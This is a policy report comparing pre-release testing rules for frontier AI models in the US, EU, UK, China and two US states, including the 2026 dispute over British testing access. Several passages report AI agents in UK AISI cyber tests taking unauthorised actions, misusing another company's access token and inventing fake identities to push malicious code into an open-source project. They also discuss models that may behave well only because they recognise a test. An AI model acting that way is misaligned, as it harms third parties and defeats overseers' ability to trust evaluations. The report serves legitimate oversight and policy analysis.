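Suppose two companies file notice of a merger on 1 March. If the agencies do nothing, the wait ends on 31 March and the companies can merge. If the agencies ask for more information on 25 March, known as a second request, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies have supplied it. If they finish supplying it on 30 June, the wait ends on 30 July. After that, the government needs a court order to stop the deal.

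| Design question | Merger review | A similar rule for models |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Deals above a published value | Models above a published threshold |
| What starts the clock? | Complete filings | Working access and complete documents |
| How long is the first period? | Usually 30 days | 30 days |
| When can it be extended? | After a second request | Once, for a stated reason |
| What if the agency does nothing? | The deal can close | The developer can launch |
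| Who can block? | A court, at the agency's request | A court, or the agency briefly until a court rules |
| How long does clearance last? | One year | Until the model changes materially |

The comparison with merger review is encouraging because the agencies issue a second request in only about 2 or 3 per cent of cases, and can end the wait early when a deal is plainly harmless. A model review could work the same way, with a few days for a minor update and the full period for a large jump in ability. The government can still challenge a merger after the wait ends.

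The second request is the part of merger review least worth copying. Companies often take months to comply, so a major investigation can last most of a year, and the agencies partly control the delay by how much information they request. Some companies withdraw their notice and file again to give officials another 30 days and avoid a second request. A merger can usually still go ahead after a long delay, but a model may be out of date before a similar process ends. An AI statute would need to limit the total wait, including extensions.

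### Writing the clock into a statute

The first choice is which models to cover. The July version of the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers can easily check whether a model exceeds this threshold, but as training methods improve, a later model may be just as dangerous with less computing. The bill let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Only developers that had both spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would have had to publish a safety framework, so a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and no sales would have been exempt.

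A test of a model's abilities, like the one in the June order, tracks the danger more closely. But a compulsory rule needs a trigger that companies can see, because it is unfair to fine a company for exceeding a secret threshold. Congress could write into law the rough public screen that Tech Policy Press suggested, and let the NSA exempt models that prove harmless in its classified tests.

The clock should start when evaluators have a working connection, the agreed version of the model and the documents they need. Otherwise an agency could hold up a launch by repeatedly declaring the submission incomplete. Under American drug law from 1938 to 1962, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, and each time the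 60 days started over. Kelsey was right to delay it, because the drug caused severe birth defects in other countries. But a less careful official could use the same method to hold back a harmless product indefinitely. One solution is to give the agency three business days to list everything missing and start the clock as soon as the developer supplies it.

Congress also has to define what the developer must wait to do. The July bill counted a model as deployed once a third party could use it, unless the third party's main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. Under that definition, sending a model to METR for testing isn't deployment, but giving it to a bank to use in its own work is. Trusted partners would therefore have to wait like everyone else. If Congress wanted them to have the model early, it would need a separate rule with its own time limit.

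A window of 30 calendar days would roughly match the European example of 20 business days. A single extension of up to 15 days could cover a broken connection, a material change to the model or a specific dangerous finding, making the maximum wait 45 days. Officials should have to give written reasons for any extension.

Much depends on what happens if the agency misses its deadline. After thalidomide, Congress changed the law so that drug companies had to wait for FDA approval, however long it took. Under a similar AI law, an understaffed agency would hold up releases. If developers could instead launch when the deadline passed without a decision, the same agency would let models through without properly reviewing them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a testing requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity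 allows. It suggests that, with about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Allowing launch by default is still constitutionally safer, provided that Congress funds enough testers.

### When could the government block a launch?

Several proposals set similar thresholds for catastrophic risk. The July bill defined it as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm had to involve certain kinds of conduct, such as the model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes an Anthropic draft that uses the same two figures and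 would let the government block a model only if the risk was also "imminent". Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

"Imminent" is hard to apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. Anthropic's lawyers could say that no attack is imminent until an attacker has the model, while the government could say that the launch itself makes an attack imminent. The July bill avoided some of this dispute by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be close but the attack may not have to be. A clearer statutory test would be whether release would probably give many more people the ability to cause catastrophic harm. The statute should also require officials to compare the model with what is already available. The July bill partly did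 this by excluding risks from information available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

A developer needs a fast way to challenge a blocking order, because winning after six months is little use if rivals have released better models by then. The law could let the Commerce Department stop a launch for 14 days, after which the model could go ahead unless a judge had extended the order. Emergency orders that federal judges issue without hearing the other side have a similar limit, normally 14 days. The judge would have to see classified test results in private. The developer's cleared lawyers should be able to see at least a summary, because evaluators make mistakes and the company can't otherwise explain why a test is wrong.

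### The bills in Congress

According to Hashim and colleagues, Congress had three serious frontier AI proposals before it on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
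| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Control over release | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Binding safety standards and power to block |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |

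Hashim and colleagues don't describe a maximum waiting period in any of the three proposals. This matters most for the MONITOR Act, because a developer that needs approval presumably can't launch while it waits. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Companies could then at least read that approach in a law. To survive a First Amendment challenge, the bill would probably need a firm deadline, a precise standard and quick access to a court.

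The FRONTIER Act focuses more on supervising the company. Under the July version, licensed verifiers would assess how the largest developers manage risk, and all large developers would face an annual audit. An annual audit can miss a model that a company trains and launches between audits. To address this, the bill included an emergency power to suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million for violating an order, according to PRIA, a commercial bill tracker. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that this version, H.R. 9925, had Republican and Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led it, hasn't formally joined Trahan's revision.

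The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, so they wouldn't have to fit all their testing into a month before launch. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. Jacobs describes the emergency power as covering a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The rest of the blocking power seems broader, and a court would want to know what makes a model unacceptable when the danger isn't immediate.

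An older bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to a plain duty to submit models. It would require every developer above a computing threshold to join an Energy Department testing programme before putting a model on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The bill's stated purpose was to give Congress evidence for later regulation.

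Some developers also want a law. Just Security quotes an OpenAI executive saying that no single laboratory should make these decisions alone, and Anthropic says it has been promoting the ideas in its draft since June. Their support makes a statute more likely, but it is also a reason to read the details closely. For example, Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

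None of the three proposals is likely to take effect soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. If the next Congress passed it unchanged in June 2027, routine testing would begin around the end of 2028.

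## What do European, British, Chinese and US state rules ask for before release?

Congress is still considering bills, but a developer that launches a frontier model worldwide already faces release rules elsewhere. China makes a company complete an official review before it opens a chatbot to the public. The European Union requires more testing for dangerous abilities than China does, but a developer can launch there without waiting for a reply from regulators. Britain relies on voluntary agreements. California and New York require developers to publish a report.

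### How the EU's law and its code fit together

The AI Act is the law, and the EU Code is one way to comply with it. Article 53 of the act covers all general-purpose models and deals mainly with documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced ones, which the act calls models with systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 American order. A developer must also notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing such a model.

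Article 55 gives little detail about how to do this. The act's recitals, which explain the law but create no duties, call for developers to test before a model first goes on the market and to use independent testers "as appropriate". The detail is in the code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer that signs can show compliance by following the code, with less paperwork than one that uses another method. However, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

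The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the testing duties. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. They must still obey Article 55 if they put a model with systemic risk on the European market, but they can argue that their own testing is enough.

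### What a signatory must do before launch

A signatory to the EU Code first needs a framework, a document describing how it assesses risks and how much risk it will accept. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. Within five business days of confirming it, the signatory must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

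The developer then assesses at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. For each one, it sets measurable tiers of risk and compares the model with them. It must leave a safety margin in case, for example, its testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. If the risk is too high, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards as needed, and repeat the assessment. These rules come close to banning the release of dangerous models, but the developer writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them.

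The developer explains its decision in a Model Report, which has to cover:

- why the risks are acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail
- all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
- what access the outside evaluators had, and any reports they wrote, as far as confidentiality allows
- whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced the decision to release

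Answers to the last point would have settled many of the doubts about the twelve cases of outside testing described earlier, but the full report goes to the AI Office. The developer only has to publish a summary, and only when necessary.

The AI Office must have the report "by the time" the model goes on the market, so a developer can send it on launch day. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must then send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the wider risks. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail.

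Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on Monday 31 May 2027 and gives its evaluators 20 business days with the model, the period the code uses as an example.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 May | Outside evaluators start testing |
| 17 May | Last day for the developer to confirm its framework |
| 24 May | Last day for the AI Office to receive a framework confirmed on 17 May |
| 28 May | Evaluators finish |
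| 31 May | The model launches, and the Model Report is due |
| 21 June | Last day for the full report, if the developer uses the extension |

The evaluators have the model for four weeks before it goes on sale. The AI Office may see the developer's criteria a week before launch, but the developer need not share any results until launch day and can take three more weeks to share most of them. The Office does not have to approve any step in this schedule.

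### The duty to use outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, in addition to their own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for and experience with model evaluations. The developer chooses them and must explain its choice in the Model Report. A government institute such as UK AISI or a private company could do the work.

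A developer can skip this step if the new model is about as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The earlier model must either have been on the market before July 2025, when the Commission published the code, or have passed a full assessment and had its Model Report sent to the AI Office. The developer must also know the earlier model well, which usually means having built it. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model that has improved only at hacking might need outside tests for cyber risks but not for biological ones.

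This exemption saves evaluators from repeating the same work for every minor update, but a developer may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. If each model then becomes the reference for the next, many small gains could add up to a large one that no outsider has tested. The code requires a full assessment of the reference model, which should limit this, but a model that skipped outside testing under the exemption might still count as fully assessed. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to fix the problem, which is longer than some models stay at the frontier.

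The other exemption applies when a developer searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must then treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is probably unavoidable while so few organisations can do the work. A developer could abuse it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept, though it would have to justify the failed search to the AI Office.

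Outside testing continues after launch. Signatories to the code commit to giving enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning where it exists. If the evaluators follow certain rules, developers may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. Developers normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt here too.

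### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

Developers have had to meet these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model for its own evaluation and require safeguards. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission's AI Office can also commission independent evaluations that include a model's source code, and ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

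These powers let the AI Office investigate a model that concerns it, but they do not require developers to submit every new model and wait before releasing it. If the AI Office reads a worrying Model Report on launch day, it must request access and run or commission tests before it acts, and the model may stay on sale in the meantime. A recall also does little about open weights that people have already downloaded.

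The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with a company's staff about how it assesses and reduces risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) expects the AI Office to use its formal powers only when these dialogues don't resolve its concerns. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published on 3 August, announced a tool for whistleblowers, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser. It named no company under investigation, which means little on the second day of enforcement. But because the AI Office prefers private discussions, outsiders will find it hard to tell how strictly it applies the code.

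### Britain's testing by agreement

UK AISI is probably the most experienced government evaluator, but it has no legal right to see a model. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 in voluntary collaboration with developers. In July 2026 he told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute their recent main models before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The developer still decides when testing starts and how long it lasts, and can leave the institute out, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1 that autumn.

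By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, after work with developers and the US government. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told companies "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. No law lets a minister enforce this appeal.

In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the British system in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). These include no statutory access to models, no safety evidence before release, no power to halt deployment and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee also noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. In July, MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)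 reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release.

The British government has changed its position several times. In July 2025, when asked about compulsory testing, a minister promised that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" (Clark 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The following May, the King's Speech listed 37 bills but no plans for further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. It did include a bill to let companies test new products under temporarily relaxed rules.

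Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. Later that month, some AI agents took unauthorised actions during UK AISI's cyber tests, in the same series in which GPT-5.6 Sol misused another company's access token. eWEEK reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by agents using Mythos 5. One of these agents invented online identities to try to persuade a maintainer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempt failed, but the incidents made the debate over compulsory testing more urgent. They also show a difficulty in drafting such a law, because a duty to test only the base model might have missed this behaviour, which occurred after the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and connected the agents to the internet.

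By September, UK ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). In October the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as hospitals and utilities. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. An opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), instead interprets it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse.

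Even on Smith's reading, the clause would be an odd basis for a sharing window. The bill would cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model or built on its open weights. In most cases that would happen only after release, so officials could test a model that a power station already uses but might not be able to require access to one that hasn't been released.

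On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test before release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that Reynolds feared Britain would pass a law and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also worry that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had recently called for testing before release to become the norm, which would not necessarily require a law.

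Some evidence supports Reynolds. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no AI statute, so something else probably explains much of its 7 per cent, such as privacy law or the ordinary work of launching in another country. The EU has far stricter AI rules, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. But the EU market is also several times larger, and a company that would accept a testing duty to sell there might not do so for Britain alone.

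### China's filing system

China's rules come closest to requiring permission. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this covers most public chatbots. An earlier draft would have required an assessment of every generative AI service before launch, but companies including Baidu and Xiaomi objected, and regulators narrowed the requirement three months later (Tech Jacks Solutions).

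In China, a company that develops, fine-tunes or independently deploys a model must make a full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* A company that builds an app directly on a model that has already passed the filing process only has to register the app with a local office of the regulator. Once the service is live, the company must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

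The company usually runs the security assessment itself or hires someone to do it. It sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial cyberspace office. Officials there can try the service themselves before passing the filing to the national regulator. The outside testers are therefore mostly state officials rather than independent researchers.

The tests mainly concern content. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the technical standard that companies follow. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields like medicine.

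To pass, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question.

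A pass mark of 90 per cent may be reasonable for offensive or inaccurate answers, but it would be far too low for help with a biological weapon, because an attacker can keep asking until one answer works. The Chinese standard also tests the answers a service gives users, while UK AISI's cyber ranges test what a model can do with tools. A model could therefore do very well in the Chinese assessment and still be able to break into a company network.

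The number of filings also suggests that each model gets a fairly light check. Digital Policy Alert counts 796 completed filings by the end of February 2026, and AppInChina counts 988 by the end of June, an increase of about 48 a month. In a month, the CAC and its local offices clear more services than the total number of models UK AISI had reported testing in its first two years. But many of the filings probably concern modified versions of the same few models, and the CAC has offices in every province to share the work.

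Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* notes that timelines and levels of review vary by type of filing. The older rules for recommendation algorithms give officials 30 working days once the paperwork is complete. The generative AI measures set no such deadline, and a full filing has often taken several months. A company that doesn't know when it can launch has a strong reason to give officials whatever answers they want, which strengthens the ideological pressure Loesel described.

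The state can keep a service off the market by not completing the service's filing. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC may take down public services that haven't filed, particularly if they have many users or produce illegal content, and that app stores must check compliance before listing them. But a company that uses a model only internally, or offers it only abroad, doesn't have to file. The measures also don't clearly cover a laboratory that only publishes its weights for others to download. China's strictest control therefore applies to chatbots, which the state could shut down later anyway, but may not apply to published weights, which are the hardest releases to undo.

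### Published reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act regulate what developers disclose. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk). Both laws cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows that New York copied much of its final text from California, including the definition of catastrophic risk.

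A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the basic contents, most of which a small developer could write in an afternoon: a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses.

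Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must do more. Their reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. These developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the framework must explain how the company uses third parties to assess risk and how it manages the danger from using a model internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that this danger includes a model getting around the company's oversight.

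Neither state requires a developer to use an outside evaluator. A company that used none can report that and launch the same day. Publishing a report doesn't give anyone access to the model, and neither law gives the state a right to test unreleased models.

The reports still have some value. A developer that has to publish "no third-party evaluators" while a rival lists five may decide to hire one. A lasting record would also make it easier to track which companies allow outside testing, which the public now learns partly from survey answers. California can impose a penalty of up to $1 million on a large developer that lies about its risks or ignores its own framework, but that is a small sum for such a company, and a state can collect it only after the model is out.

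The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that prohibition, which would have been the state's clearest ground for stopping a launch.

### Who has to prove that a model is safe?

| | Must outsiders test the model? | Who tests? | When? | Can the state stop a release? |
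|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, signatories | Yes, with two exemptions | The developer and evaluators it chooses | Before market placement, and again afterwards | It has no approval step, but can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| EU, other developers | Only "as appropriate" | Mainly the developer | Before market placement | Same powers |
| UK | No | UK AISI and private evaluators, by agreement | When the developer allows it | It has no specific power over AI models |
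| China | Yes, through official review | The company or its contractor, then officials | Before a public service opens | Yes |
| California and New York | No | The developer | Before deployment, with a report due by then | No, but it can seek penalties afterwards |

The differences matter most when the evidence is unclear, such as when a developer is due to launch the next day and its testers still disagree about whether the model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

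In China, a company must satisfy officials before it releases a service, so a doubt about something they test for is enough to block the release. This protects the public if officials test for the right dangers, but it also lets them delay a harmless product without showing that anything is wrong with it.

Before launch, the EU puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to explain in writing why the risk is acceptable. The code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, so an unsure signatory should lean towards waiting. But the developer itself judges whether its explanation is good enough. After launch, the burden shifts to the AI Office, which needs evidence before it can order a recall.

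In Britain the evaluators have to persuade the developer that there is a problem. They can do this well when they have found a working jailbreak, which the developer can try for itself, but less well when they have had only a few days and can report little more than a suspicion. The committee's proposed duty to prevent harm would strengthen their position, because a company that ignored a warning could later have to defend that choice in court.

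California and New York leave it to the attorney general to show that a developer lied or broke its own rules. But the developer holds nearly all the evidence, and the attorney general's office may see only what the developer has published. This arrangement would be reasonable if the state could examine the model.

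## What happens when several governments want the same model first?

Sharing an unreleased model with several governments is harder than publishing the same safety report in California and New York, because one government may want to finish its tests before the others begin. In September 2026 it emerged that the United States had asked to go first in this way, ahead of Britain, and that British testers had already missed at least one model.

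### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026) notes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. METR, another outside evaluator, had tested the model. At launch, Anthropic said that only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

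UK AISI could still have tested Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same model. But that version's safeguards make it a poor substitute when an evaluator wants to measure dangerous abilities.

A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The official also said that the developers were American companies.

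Most of this account depends on unnamed sources. Politico cited one person familiar with the matter and one senior US official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, but Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

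Nobody has published the date of the request, so its connection to Mythos 5.1 is uncertain. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that White House action in September prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. But UK AISI would have needed access in August to test it before a launch on 1 September. Either the request came earlier than Butcher suggests, or Anthropic had another reason for the restriction.

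The official's claim about a standing policy would fit an earlier date, but it's hard to reconcile with how the companies had treated UK AISI until then. The institute tested Mythos 5 before its June launch. It also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days after Mythos 5.1. The claim could still be true if American agencies had finished with both models before the British started. Ticong points out that Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected American organisations, so that restriction alone doesn't explain why Anthropic treated its successor differently.

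The request may have affected more models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects it to three models launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company confirmed to Kelly that it had withheld its models from the institute.

Britain responded mildly in public, with the Cabinet Office saying that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The Financial Times' sources said officials were worried in private, and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards.

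Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied privately. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that UK AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Trump's representatives and the two companies named in the original request did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Cabinet Office confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models again, but the White House has not publicly explained the reversal.

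The institute has since tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. The model's system card has a section on UK AISI's tests, according to the contents list of Mowshowitz's review. It is still unclear how long the testers had, whether American agencies went first, and whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

### Fifty-eight days or thirty

Suppose a developer gives the US government the full 30 days allowed by the June order and gives UK AISI the 20 business days that the EU Code uses as an example. The model is ready on Monday 6 September 2027.

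| Arrangement | US tests | UK tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Britain waits until the US finishes | 6 September to 5 October | 6 October to 2 November | 58 days |
| Both start together | 6 September to 5 October | 6 September to 1 October | 30 days |
| The US starts a week earlier | 6 September to 5 October | 13 September to 8 October | 33 days |

Testing the model at the same time rather than one after the other saves four weeks. Giving the United States a week alone with the model first adds only three days, because Britain's 20 business days take less than 30 calendar days and most of the two periods still overlap.

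Each additional government that insists on its own turn adds about 28 days. If four governments test the model one after another, the total is 114 days, and the developer may have a better model ready by then.

A developer probably wouldn't wait even 58 days. British law doesn't require it to give UK AISI any time with the model before release, so it could launch on 6 October without doing so. A rule giving the home country first access is therefore more likely to deprive other governments of early access than to delay the launch.

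One way around this is for UK AISI to do its tests during the partner phase that follows the 30 days. This would not add to the delay if the phase lasted four weeks. GPT-5.6's partner phase lasted only 12 days, which would have given the institute about eight or nine business days.

### What it takes to test at the same time

Two governments testing a model at the same time need about as much help from the developer as two testing in turn, but they need it in the same month. If each requires three engineers for four weeks, the developer needs six at once, when those engineers are also preparing the launch. Time zones add delays, because nine in the morning in London is one in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. If each answer takes until the next day, five questions that each depend on the previous answer use up a quarter of a 20-day window. The developer could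 avoid much of this delay by keeping a few engineers in London.

Both governments also need the same checkpoint. Anthropic lets outside evaluators test different versions of a model. If American testers find a model harmless and British testers find it dangerous, they may have tested different versions. The developer could give each version an identifying code and send both governments any update on the same day. The governments would also have to agree on settings such as the number of tokens per attempt.

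Even when two institutes test identical versions of a model, they can get different results by chance. Suppose the model breaks into a practice network in 40 per cent of attempts, and each institute runs ten. Their counts will differ by three or more about a quarter of the time, so one could easily report three successes and the other six. The institutes should pool their attempts before they debate the difference.

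Shared testing also requires secure connections, because each government adds another set of accounts through which someone could misuse an unrestricted model. After Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in UK AISI's cyber tests in July, the institute stopped enabling internet access by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Governments that test together should agree on such rules beforehand, because an accident at one institute could make the developer cut off both.

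Some disagreements will remain after everyone has checked the versions, settings and sample sizes. In October 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses of the Mythos 5 incident on the same day. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The newer models are probably safer if training improved them, but if they recognised the test, their good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how they would act elsewhere.

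Two governments could have the same dispute a week before a launch. Each could rerun the other's most important test within, say, three business days. If they still disagreed, both would send their findings to the developer, which would respond in writing to the more worrying findings. Neither government would have to adopt the other's conclusion, but they couldn't hide an inconvenient result by waiting for agreement.

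### Should the home country go first?

The American argument for going first is that the government should have a head start in defending its own networks, which is reasonable for models that are very good at hacking. Each additional organisation with access gives thieves another target. The company's home government can also enforce secrecy on the company more easily than a foreign government can.

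However, UK AISI normally sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers, so its tests put American networks at risk mainly if someone misuses the connection or an agent escapes the test. The July incidents show that this can happen. Better containment would reduce the risk without a month's delay. Excluding the institute also deprives American developers of a tester that has repeatedly found weaknesses in their safeguards.

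A company's home country can also be hard to determine. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. And if the United States can claim priority because a company is American, France can do the same with Mistral, and China with DeepSeek. American testers would then have to wait for those models, including open-weight ones, which nobody can withdraw after release.

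Under home-first testing, other governments also depend on the home government's goodwill. The president's staff could use access as a bargaining chip in a trade dispute. No public evidence shows that this happened in September, but it is hard to rule out because the request had no published terms or end date.

### Joint testing

The American and British institutes have tested models together, beginning with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also began joint exercises that year. Its first members included Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

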